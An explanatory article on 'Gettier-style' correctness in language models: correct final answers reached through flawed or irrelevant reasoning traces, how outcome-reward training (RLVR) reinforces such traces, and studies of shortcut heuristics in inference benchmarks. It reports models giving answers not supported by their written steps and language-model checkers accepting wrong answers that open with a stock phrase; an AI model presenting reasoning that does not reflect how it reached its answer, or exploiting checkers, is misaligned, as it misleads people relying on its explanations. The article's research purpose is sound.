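# Right answers by luck: Gettier-style correctness in language model reasoning

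## What a Gettier case is, and how a language model can be right by luck

A language model can answer a question correctly even though the reasoning it wrote does not lead to that answer. One error in the steps may cancel another, or the steps may have nothing to do with the conclusion. Anyone who checks only the answer will notice nothing wrong. Philosophers call a similar situation in people a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Gettier argued that a person can have good reasons for a true belief and still not know it, because the belief is true by luck. This matters in practice for language models because developers now teach them to reason largely by rewarding correct final answers.

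### Justified, true and still not knowledge

Gettier attacked the definition of knowledge on which a person S knows a proposition P exactly when P is true, S believes P, and S is justified in believing P. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Suppose William flips a coin, feels sure for no particular reason that it will land tails, and is right. Few people would say that he knew. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), according to which this "traditional" definition was never as widely held as its critics made it sound.

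The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, for example when they trust a normally reliable source that happens to be wrong. The second is that if S is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P, and accepts Q for that reason, then S is also justified in believing Q. A false belief can entail a true one, so S can deduce a true Q from a justified but false P. S is then justified in believing Q, but whatever makes Q true played no part in how S arrived at it.

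In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. So Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He sees that this entails that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and he believes it on that ground. In fact Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has excellent reasons for it, but he does not know it, because the coins that make it true are his own and his evidence is about Jones's.

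In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. From this he deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city he picks at random because he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Such cases are older than Gettier's paper. Bertrand Russell described a person who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. Nearly all epistemologists now accept that these cases refute the definition, but they have not agreed on a replacement.

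An examiner who asked Smith only for his conclusion would have to mark him right. Similarly, a program that checks only a language model's final answer will mark a correct one right even if the model reached it by luck.

### How a model answers and a program marks the answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the question and everything written so far. Developers can ask for the reasoning as well as the answer. For example, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a training prompt with instructions to put the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the final answer inside another. The text in the first pair is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

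This procedure doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from the trace. The model samples both in the same way, and the answer depends on the question and what the model learned in earlier training, as well as on the steps just written. A model can write a poor argument and then the correct number, like a student who half remembers the solution from class.

An answer is easy to check when the question has one definite result. The mathematics and physics prompts in *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) required the last line of every response to consist of four hash marks and the answer, so that a program could find it. In other systems, the answer goes in a box. The program, known as a verifier or checker, extracts the answer and compares it with the known correct one. Comparing the characters exactly would be too strict, because 12/36 and 1/3 are the same number.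 Rule-based verifiers therefore use large sets of hand-written rules about which expressions count as equal, as *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes, but these rules don't cover the reasoning trace.

The verdict can then serve as a training signal. The model makes several complete attempts at a problem, called rollouts; Shu and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 64 questions before updating the model. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A process reward depends instead on the quality of the steps, which someone or something has to judge one by one.

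Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces it to two 2024 papers, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) lists it alongside two other common ways of refining a model after its initial training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and preference tuning, in which it learns to satisfy a judge trained on people's preferences. In RLVR the judge is an ordinary program, which makes the method cheap because nobody has to label the model's responses by hand. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant recipe for mathematical reasoning.

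The simplest form of the update shows what becomes of the reasoning trace. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, start from a standard estimator, which in expectation moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here x is the problem, y_t is the token at position t of the rollout, π_θ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the problem and the preceding tokens, and R is the reward. Each term of the sum is the direction that would make one token more likely, and R multiplies every term. When R is 1, the update raises the probability of every token in the rollout, including the tokens in a false intermediate step. Current algorithms refine this (GRPO, the best known, scores each rollout against the average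 of its group), but with an outcome reward, the update still depends on whether the final answer is correct.

### Two right answers from flawed steps

Shu and colleagues publish several rollouts from their own training runs that reached the correct answer by flawed reasoning. The models were small, with one to eight billion parameters, and most of the problems are elementary, so the flaws are easy to see.

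In one problem, Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book, and an hour ago she was on page 60. The problem asks how many more hours she will take to finish. The model first works out that 210 − 90 = 120 pages remain. It then subtracts in the wrong order to find how many pages she read in the last hour, writing 60 − 90 = −30. In the last step it drops the minus sign and divides 120 pages by 30 pages an hour to get 4 hours, which is the correct answer.

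The paper classes this solution to the Jo problem as logic that is "fundamentally broken" or uses wrong operations that happen to work. That seems too harsh. The model subtracted in the wrong order and then dropped the resulting minus sign. Correcting the order gives the standard solution, step for step. Even uncorrected, the procedure would give the right speed for any pair of page numbers, as long as Jo reads forwards.

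The second problem is multiple choice. Which of these numbers does *not* round to 65.14 at the nearest hundredth: (A) 65.141, (B) 65.138, (C) 65.1339999, (D) 65.1401 or (E) 65.14444? The correct answer is C, which rounds to 65.13. In one rollout, the model writes that 65.141 rounds to 65.14 at the nearest hundredth and to 65.141 at the nearest thousandth, and concludes that the answer is C. Both statements are true, but they are about option A, and the trace never checks C. If the numbers at B and C were swapped, both statements would still be true, but the correct answer would be B.

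Another rollout on the same question looks more thorough, but its reasoning is arguably worse. It lists two possible roundings for each of the five options, including 65.13 or 65.14 for C and 65.1 or 65.15 for A. According to this list, A is the option that cannot round to 65.14, but the model picks C.

The rounding answers are lucky correct answers, meaning correct final answers that the steps given do not support. Jo's answer of four hours is not lucky, because the steps support it once the sign is corrected. Both are flawed positives, meaning solutions with a correct final answer and at least one invalid step. In the first rounding rollout, the invalid step is the leap to C. Because flawed positives include harmless slips like Jo's, counting them does not give the number of lucky answers.

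Existing categories do not match this distinction. The category that includes Jo's slip also includes a problem in which Viggo pays for an $80 shirt with $20 and $10 bills, using one more $20 bill than $10 bills. The correct number of $10 bills is 2. The model first decides that there are 11, calculates a total of $130, subtracts this from $80, writes the result as $20, and divides by 10 to get 2. No small repair would turn this into a solution. Another category, "Reasoning Shortcuts", covers solutions that leave out some of the working but whose steps and answer are correct. These are flawed positives only if the missing working contains an invalid step.

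"Lucky" here describes only how the answer relates to the written steps, not how the model came to choose C. The trace alone can't show whether the model guessed one of the five letters, recalled a similar question from its training data, or compared the numbers correctly without writing the comparison down.

The parallel with Gettier is also looser than the shared name suggests. Smith reasons well from a premise he is justified in believing, but the premise is false and his conclusion is true only by luck. The rounding trace contains no good argument that could go wrong, so in that respect it is closer to William and his coin. Like Smith's case, it has a true conclusion and stated grounds that have no bearing on why the conclusion is true.

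### When the accepted answer is wrong

A verifier false positive is a different failure with a confusingly similar name. It occurs when the checker accepts a wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives an example from an audit of checkers, in which one accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A model that answered 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000 would have received the full reward. The fault is in how the checker compares answers, and a programmer can fix it.

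The confusion arises because several authors, including Shu and colleagues, use "false positive" for a right answer from bad reasoning. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on a medical reasoning model, applies the term when a model picks the correct letter after illogical or factually wrong reasoning. Checker errors and right answers from bad reasoning call for different remedies. Cai and colleagues treat an unreliable checker as a noisy channel, in which a wrong answer gets a reward of 1 with probability ρ₀ and a right answer gets a 0 with probability ρ₁. A trainer who knows these rates can correct the rewards for them on average. But even if both rates were zero, the rounding rollout would still get a 1, because its final answer is right.

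Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* puts their precision at 0.99 or higher, so at most about one accepted answer in a hundred is wrong. Their usual mistake is to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. Checkers that are themselves language models can accept wrong answers far more often. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which such checkers accepted between 35 and 66.8 percent of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

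| Solution | Final answer | Do the written steps support it? | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | Right | Yes | 1 |
| Jo's 4 hours (flawed positive, harmless slip) | Right | Yes, after a small repair | 1 |
| Option C in the rounding question (flawed positive, lucky correct answer) | Right | No | 1 |
| 10,001 accepted for 10,000 (verifier false positive) | Wrong | No | 1 |

The training algorithm receives only the last column. This may do little harm, because bad reasoning should produce wrong answers far more often than right ones, so over many thousands of problems the rewards should still favour models that reason well. But a bad habit that produces right answers often enough also earns rewards, and on a multiple-choice question with five options, even a random guess is right one time in five. There is some evidence that models reach right answers through bad reasoning.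 *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that a model trained with outcome rewards scored much lower on competition problems when its reasoning had to be right as well as its answer.

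## What counts as luck in a model's correct answer

Whether a model was right by luck depends on what counts as luck, which philosophers have disagreed about for sixty years. After Gettier's paper, many tried to repair the definition of knowledge by adding a condition to exclude luck. Each condition describes something that can go wrong between a person's reasons and a true belief, and researchers can turn most of these conditions into experiments on language models.

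Such experiments are easier to run on models than on people. Answering one question influences how a person answers a similar one soon afterward. Vardi and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* that a researcher can ask a model variants of a question in separate sessions, so that one answer doesn't affect the next.

### From conditions on knowledge to tests of a model

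One early response to Gettier required that a person's justification rest on no false belief. *First-Class and Coach-Class Knowledge* (Paulson, 2023) traces this requirement to Michael Clark in 1963. It rules out both of Gettier's cases, since Smith relies on false beliefs about Jones. Applying it to a model means checking each step of the reasoning trace for false claims.

The condition is too strict. In a variant of the Ford case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, Smith is having coffee with Brown in Barcelona. Smith still believes, wrongly, that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. But Smith can see Brown, so he knows that the inferred claim is true. A model that solves a problem in two independent ways and makes a mistake in one of them is in a similar position. A fairer test is to delete the false step and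 everything that depends on it, then check whether the remaining steps support the answer.

Even the relaxed condition does not exclude every lucky case. Pete knows that Sure-Fire matches have always lit when struck, so he believes the one in his hand will light. That match is the first defective one the company has made, and it lights only because a burst of radiation happens to hit it. All Pete's evidence is true, but his belief is correct only by luck.

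The rounding rollout that chose option C after two true statements about option A contains no false premise, but its conclusion does not follow from its premises. Clark added his condition to the requirement of justification, so he could assume that the inference was good. Anyone grading a model's trace has to check the inferences as well as the premises.

Robert Nozick proposed a different condition in 1981, now known as sensitivity. As Vardi and Sedoc summarise it, a belief is sensitive if the person would stop holding it in nearby circumstances in which it was false. This is hard to apply to arithmetic, because 120 divided by 30 could not have been anything but 4. The nearest equivalent is to change the problem so that the correct answer changes, and see whether the model's answer changes with it. If Jo had been on page 50 an hour ago instead of page 60, she would need three more hours,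 and a model that still answered four would fail the test.

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard both defended versions of this condition. Pritchard's version, as given in Paulson's *Luck and Reasons* (2023), requires the belief to be true in nearly all of the closest possible worlds where the person forms it in the same way. A researcher can approximate this by sampling the model's answer again, rewording the question, or shuffling the options. It is less clear how often the model has to be right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pritchard counts a belief as lucky if it is false in a majority of nearby worlds. A correct answer that the model gives in 60 percent of samples would not be lucky by that standard, but it would not meet the "nearly all" standard for safety.

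Alvin Goldman first suggested in 1967 that the fact that makes a belief true must also help cause it. This condition is hard to apply to mathematics, because facts about numbers don't cause anything. It also seems to allow some lucky beliefs. Suppose Henry is driving through a county where a farmer has put up fake barns that look real from the road. He happens to look at one of the few real ones and believes it is a barn. The barn causes his belief, yet most people would say he was lucky.

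Process reliabilism, which Goldman later championed, makes justification depend on whether the process that produced a belief tends to produce true ones. For a model, the natural measure of this is accuracy over many problems of the same kind, but that accuracy can't show whether a particular answer was lucky. In a case by William Harper, Smith has excellent, reliable evidence that Jones owns a Ford, because Jones has long owned a Ford Pinto. A bomb then destroys the Pinto at the same moment that Jones wins a Ford Falcon in the state lottery. Smith's belief still comes from a reliable process, but it is now true by luck. Likewise, a model with 95 percent accuracy may have reached some of its correct answers by luck.

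Sosa also distinguished a performance that merely succeeds from an "apt" one, which succeeds through competence. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. The distinction is hard to test from the outside, because the experimenter has to show that the relevant ability explains the success. One partial test is to remove information that a competent solver would need. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes how Biran and colleagues did this. They set aside facts that a model could still predict when critical parts of the question were missing, on the grounds that the model must have been guessing.

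The basing relation requires a person to hold a belief *because of* the reasons that support it. Chacón Sartori's example is a student who ignores the teacher's sound explanation and gives the right answer anyway. Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering the steps and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Four cases where the tests disagree

Suppose four models each give a correct answer.

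The first model makes some irrelevant remarks, then picks C at random on a five-option question. The second was trained many times on a competition problem and has memorized the answer, 204. It writes a derivation that doesn't lead to 204, then gives 204 as its answer.

The third model adds the numbers whenever a word problem contains "altogether". Asked how many apples Tom has altogether if he has 5 in one bag and 3 in another, it writes 5 + 3 = 8. This works on most school problems. It fails if Anna and Ben have 12 apples altogether, Anna has 5, and the question is how many Ben has.

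The fourth has to find how long a train takes if it leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. It writes that 9:40 to 11:00 is 70 minutes, when it is 80, and that 11:00 to 11:15 is 25 minutes, when it is 15. The sum is 95 minutes, which is correct.

The table gives the results one would expect from these descriptions. They are not measurements.

| Case | Are the steps sound? | Right when sampled again? | Right after the numbers change? | Right on most similar problems? | Does the answer depend on the steps? |
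|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | No | Rarely | Rarely | No | No |
| Recalled answer, invented derivation | No | Yes | No | Only on problems it has memorised | No |
| "Altogether" cue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on ordinary problems | Yes |
| Two errors that cancel | No | Usually, by a sound route | Usually, by a sound route | Yes, if its arithmetic is normally good | Yes |

Only the guess fails every test. The recalled answer isn't lucky by the safety test, because the model will produce 204 however often a researcher asks, and probably under light rewording too. A student who remembers the answer from a good textbook isn't lucky either. The student knows it, and Goldman included memory among the causes that can produce knowledge. But the student has no proof, and the model's invented derivation doesn't provide one either. The recalled answer is still a lucky correct answer as defined earlier,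 since that term concerns only whether the written steps support the answer. The fault, however, lies in the derivation, which contributes nothing to the answer.

A belief can also be both safe and lucky. Jennifer Lackey showed this with another barn case, which Paulson discusses in *Luck and Reasons*. Janice drives into a town full of fake barns and looks at the only real one. The townspeople always put the real barn at the southern edge, and Janice, who grew up on that spot, would never have looked anywhere else. Her belief could hardly have been false, but her reason for it, that the thing looks like a barn, is no better than Henry's.

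Lackey constructs such cases by finding a feature that nearly always accompanies both the belief and its truth but has nothing to do with the person's reasons. Test writers could construct one by accident. If the correct option on a test is always the longest, a model that always picks the longest option will be right every time, and resampling won't reveal the luck. Paulson concludes that to identify luck we have to assess the person's reasons, not only ask what would have happened in other circumstances. He calls his support for this conclusion strong but inconclusive. If he is right, resampling a model's answers can't replace reading its reasoning steps.

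But reading the steps will not show that the model relies on the "altogether" cue, since a competent solver would also write 5 + 3 = 8. The reliance shows only on a problem where the word appears and addition is wrong. Whether the model's method counts as reliable therefore depends on the problems around it. The method is reliable on an ordinary worksheet. But if most of the problems are trick questions, the model is like Henry among the fake barns, and its occasional right answers look lucky, even if it could give the same answers to the same questions on an ordinary worksheet.

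The train problem shows that the result of resampling depends on where it starts. If resampled from the start, a model that is usually good at arithmetic will normally get 95 minutes by the correct route, so the answer looks safe. But Pritchard's condition covers only cases where the belief is formed in the same way. A researcher can come closer to this by restarting the model just after it has written "70 minutes" and sampling the rest many times. Most continuations should then add the correct 15 minutes and get the wrong answer, 85. Yet the original answer does depend on the written steps, since replacing 70 with 80 and leaving the second error in place would give 105. It therefore passes the basing test even though it was right by pure luck.

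### Measuring stability when nobody knows the right answer

Vardi and Sedoc turned this kind of stability into a graded measure for questions without an agreed answer, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. They borrowed the term "warrant" from Alvin Plantinga, who uses it for the quality that turns a true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it.

Their procedure has four levels. The researchers first ask the model to choose, then repeat the question ten times. Next they change the question's form without changing the decision, for example by swapping the two options or asking which is worse instead of which is better. They then narrow the context in eight ways, for example to engineering students, and finally broaden or shift it in eight more, for example to high-school students. If the model reverses its choice at either of the first two levels, the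 recommendation is labeled "No Warrant". If it first reverses in a narrower context, the recommendation is labeled "Conditional Warrant", and if it reverses only in a broader or related one, "Basic Warrant". If it never reverses, the recommendation is labeled "Strong Warrant".

Results varied widely between seven models on 100 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol got No Warrant on 25 and Strong Warrant on 36, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got No Warrant on 81. Stated confidence was sometimes a poor guide. Two models reported 100 percent confidence about whether a musician does better to sell out a 100-seat venue or fill three quarters of a 1,000-seat one. Both changed their answer when the researchers repeated the question.

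There was no answer key, so Vardi and Sedoc looked for indirect support. People tended to agree more about recommendations that had more warrant, and the association was statistically significant for six of the seven models. The researchers also used 40 questions for which experts had written or checked the expected category in advance. The models' labels matched exactly on 30 to 60 percent of these, depending on the model, compared with the 25 percent expected from picking one of the four categories at random.

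These results support the measure as a rough guide to how far a recommendation extends, but they provide little evidence about luck in reasoning, because the models returned only their choice and no steps to assess. A deeper difficulty is that the measure doesn't match the theory behind it. Vardi and Sedoc draw on Keith DeRose's idea that a person's position is stronger if their belief would keep matching the truth in situations further from the actual one. Their procedure records only whether the recommendation stays the same, although the correct answer may change. A model that repeats 204 after the numbers have changed is stable but wrong. Vardi and Sedoc recognise a version of this problem and warn that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for everything.

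### Errors that do no harm

Some false steps in reasoning seem not to prevent knowledge. In *First-Class and Coach-Class Knowledge*, Paulson discusses a professor who believes there are 50 students in her class. She sees that she has 60 handouts and infers that there are enough. But she has miscounted the students, and there are 51. Her reasoning depends on a false belief, yet many people would say she knows she has enough handouts.

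Some philosophers hold that a false premise always rules out knowledge, but Peter Klein argues that it sometimes doesn't. In his example, a man remembers his secretary telling him on Friday about an appointment on Monday. The secretary actually told him on Thursday. Klein thinks the man knows about the appointment, in part because his false belief entails a true proposition, that the secretary told him, which supports the same conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the man may not be able to believe the false proposition without also believing the true one. If so, he has a true premise after all, and the example is no different from the one about coffee with Brown in Barcelona.

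Paulson proposes a compromise in which the professor lacks knowledge in the strictest sense but has "coach-class" knowledge, because her reasons closely resemble good ones and support the conclusion in the same way. Resemblance alone isn't enough. He imagines a detective who hears from an informant that the culprit wore a blue jacket, and from a railway porter that a suspect named Huston wore one too. Huston is guilty, and his jacket was green, but the informant made his story up and the porter is colour-blind. Although green is close to blue, the detective lacks even coach-class knowledge because his reasons came from worthless testimony.

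This suggests sorting flawed positives by replacing the false step with the nearest true one and checking whether the rest of the argument still works. Jo's solution passes because it still gives four hours with 30 in place of −30. The train solution fails because using the correct 80 minutes gives 105.

The professor also has a margin for error that most mathematics problems don't allow. Sixty handouts are enough for any class of up to 60, so a small miscount makes no difference. When a problem requires an exact number, a wrong number in a step that matters usually makes the answer wrong unless a second error cancels it out. Multiple-choice questions allow more error, since a rough estimate may be enough to pick the right option.

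### How far the comparison with Gettier goes

Gettier's Smith had a good argument and was right by luck, but a bad trace may contain no good argument at all, as the rounding rollout showed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists lucky guesses, inferences from false premises, and invalid reasoning as separate ways to hold a true belief by luck. Many alleged Gettier cases in language models are lucky guesses or cases of invalid reasoning.

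Of the four cases above, the train problem comes closest to a Gettier case. If the model's arithmetic is normally reliable, it is arguably justified in writing "70 minutes", and it uses that figure to reach its answer. A purer case would need a good source that contains an error. Suppose a user gives a model a normally accurate company directory that wrongly lists Jones as the owner of a Ford, and the model validly infers that someone in the office owns one. If Jones's colleague Brown owns a Ford, the model's answer is correct, but for reasons unrelated to the directory. A grader who checked only the model's inferences would find no fault.

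The comparison also assumes that models have beliefs. Chacón Sartori cites Sambrotta, who argues that language models follow statistical patterns rather than genuine norms of inference. Chacón Sartori avoids the issue by following Daniel Dennett in applying terms such as "belief" to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. He makes no claim about inner experience.

Fierro and colleagues offer definitions of belief for language models. The simplest requires a model to give a proposition high confidence relative to the alternatives. A stricter one also requires it to believe everything that follows from the proposition and nothing that contradicts it. They tested these on Llama 3 8B, which answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The model fails the strict definition because these answers contradict each other. Many people would fail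 it too, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

If knowledge is justified true belief, the same model does count as knowing that platypuses are mammals, because it could give a correct step-by-step explanation when asked. This standard seems too easy to meet, since the explanation came in reply to a separate request and nothing shows that the model's original answer depended on that reasoning. A model that recalled the answer and derived it correctly only afterwards would also pass.

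Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about 100 people, roughly half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54 percent of the philosophers said no and 11 percent said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31 percent said no and 34 percent said yes. The share who said models could have knowledge in theory was higher in both groups, at 24 percent of the philosophers and 55 percent of the computer scientists.

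The groups agreed more about what knowledge is. Of the philosophers, 62 percent favoured the most popular definition overall, that knowledge comes from intellectual virtue, as did 57 percent of the computer scientists. On this view, a person who reaches the truth by accident doesn't know it, even if they followed a good procedure. Many respondents therefore favoured a definition that excludes luck, but they disagreed about whether models meet it. The sample was small, the researchers recruited it through mailing lists and their own contacts, and the answers date from 2024. The survey is better evidence that experts are divided than of how many hold each view.

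### Right actions with wrong explanations

Chacón Sartori applied the idea of epistemic luck to two engineering tasks in which a model had to act as well as explain. In each round, the main model, Claude Opus 4.5, received measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change, and then saw the result.

One task was to make programs run faster by giving hints to a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. The model had twelve possible hints and could see only indirect measurements, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. The other task was to improve the training of a small image-recognition network by adjusting settings such as the learning rate. The model had 24 possible changes and could directly see the network's errors and training progress.

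Chacón Sartori found that on the compiler task, 72 percent of actions improved the outcome, but only 41 percent of the model's hypotheses correctly predicted how the measurements would change. On the network task, the figures were 60 percent for actions and 90 percent for hypotheses.

In one compiler run, the model proposed a change to reduce failed memory look-ups. The program ran up to 1.27 percent faster, but the rate of failed look-ups hardly changed from 22.17 percent. Chacón Sartori treats this as success by luck, since the improvement must have come from something else. In one network run, the model correctly diagnosed unstable training, but its remedy increased the network's error on held-out data by about 50 percent.

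The two gaps differ by 61 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 33.1 to 91.3, so the real difference could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the reported one. If both rates cover the same rounds, the action succeeded while the hypothesis failed in at least 31 percent of the compiler rounds, and possibly in as many as 59 percent.

These cases may not all be luck. A hypothesis could be right even though the measurements were too coarse to confirm it, and Chacón Sartori estimates that his success rates for hypotheses could be off by 10 to 15 points. He attributes the reversal between the tasks to how much the model could observe, but he didn't vary that alone. The tasks also differ in the number of possible actions and in how much established advice the training data would have contained. He claims only that the pattern can occur, not that it is common. The headline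 figure of 72 percent for compiler actions is also uncertain, because a side experiment on how much history to give the model reports average success rates of 33.3 and 20 percent, and the paper doesn't reconcile the figures.

Chacón Sartori goes further and concludes that the models' actions lack a proper basis in their explanations. The experiment doesn't establish this. A model may have chosen a hint because it wrongly believed the hint would reduce failed look-ups. The action would rest on the explanation and succeed by luck, much as the answer to the train problem did. An action can also rest on a correct explanation and fail, as when a doctor prescribes a drug because of a correct diagnosis and the drug doesn't work. To find out whether the explanation guided the action, an experimenter would have to change the explanation and see whether the model chose differently.

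## Language inference tests that models pass with surface cues

In 2018 and 2019, several research groups tested whether models performing a task called natural language inference relied on surface cues, like the word "altogether" in the earlier example. They found that a model could score well on the standard tests with very little inference.

In a language inference test, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. Most datasets also separate hypotheses that contradict the premise from "neutral" ones, which may or may not be true. For example, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. It entails that at least three people are on the dock. The hypothesis that she sells the sticks to provide for her family is neutral,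 and the hypothesis that she is taking no money for them contradicts the premise.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, quote Yoav Goldberg's view that solving natural language inference perfectly would take human-level understanding of language.

Right answers from the models of that period can come from shortcuts, but they can't be lucky correct answers in the sense used so far, because the models returned only a label, with no reasoning trace.

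### Right answers without the premise

The bamboo example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI). Its creators showed online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the single words and pairs of neighboring words in these hypotheses, without the premises. If the hypotheses contained no clues, the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3 percent of the time, but it was right 67 percent of the time. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from fiction, letters and telephone calls, it scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent on the two test sets, where the most common label is right about 35 percent of the time.

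The clues came from the workers' habits. The easiest way to contradict a caption about someone doing something is to write that the person is sleeping or that nobody is there. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a cause or a purpose. For entailed ones, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example paired a caption about two dogs running through a field with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors".

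Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network on the hypotheses alone from ten datasets, and it did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. On one of the six, it scored 86.6 percent, while the best published result from a model that saw both sentences was 80.6 percent. Some of this success was legitimate, since one hypothesis in that dataset states that experts were sentient, which anyone can accept without reading the premise. On another dataset, the clue seems to have been bad grammar. Its creators had made non-entailed hypotheses by replacing one word with a poor substitute, which produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that the network had correctly labeled as not entailed and found that only 20 percent were grammatical, compared with 88 percent of 50 that it had correctly labeled as entailed.

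These experiments show that a model could do well on the tests without the premise, but models that had the premise may still have used it. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split each test into easy items, which their classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three models given the premise scored 93.4 percent on the easy SNLI items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones.

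Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The gap supports this, but 72.7 percent is about twice what guessing among three labels would give, so the models had also learned something else, which may not have been inference. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" turns the word into a clue for the other two labels.

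### Three shortcuts that use both sentences

A model that reads both sentences can still take a shortcut, for example by checking whether they share words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for three such shortcuts, which they call heuristics. Each is a special case of the one above it in the table.

| Heuristic | The model assumes that a premise entails | Pair on which this fails | MultiNLI training pairs for / against | BERT's accuracy on entailed / non-entailed test pairs |
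|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 / 261 | 95% / 16% |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 / 72 | 99% / 4% |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 / 58 | 98% / 16% |

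An example with invented numbers shows how an ordinary test can miss such a shortcut. Suppose a test contains 1,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and 900 of them are entailments. A model that always answers "entailed" scores 90 percent on these pairs. On a second test, with 500 entailed and 500 non-entailed pairs of the same kind, it scores 50 percent. The invented proportion is close to the real one in MultiNLI's training data, where 89 percent of the high-overlap pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted support the heuristic.

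Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), is balanced like the second test. They wrote 30 sentence templates, half for entailed pairs and half for non-entailed ones, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that made sense together in any order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just for being absurd, such as one about a book reading a student. Where a template depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in each relevant construction in the training data.

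Four models trained on MultiNLI, including Google's 2018 language model BERT, answered "entailed" almost every time on HANS. BERT scored 84 percent on the ordinary MultiNLI test, but its six HANS scores average about 55 percent. Those scores were near-perfect where the right answer was "entailed" and very low where it wasn't, which is what a fixed rule would produce. A model that guessed would get about half of each kind right.

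The sentences are also hard for people. Online workers got 76 percent right, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 participants for failing simple control questions. But the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75 percent) and non-entailed pairs (77 percent), so they were probably not following the same rule as the models. Three trained linguists averaged 97 percent.

### Arguments with the conclusion reversed

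In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model reads a claim and a reason for it, then chooses which of two statements connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct statement, called the warrant, is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The incorrect one, that they all do, would support the opposite claim.

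*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) treats its task as a test of real reasoning. It reports that models did no better than guessing after reversed arguments were added to the training data, and concludes that a model can't solve the task from the words alone. BERT's best run later scored 77 percent, about three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, then trained BERT on the two candidate warrants without the claim or the reason, and its best run still scored 71 percent.

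One of the clues was the word "not". Niven and Kao define a cue's coverage, ξ, as the share of items in which it appears in just one of the two warrants. Its productivity, π, is the share of those items in which that warrant is correct. If a model follows the cue wherever it applies and guesses elsewhere, its expected score is

$$\xi\pi + \frac{1-\xi}{2}.$$

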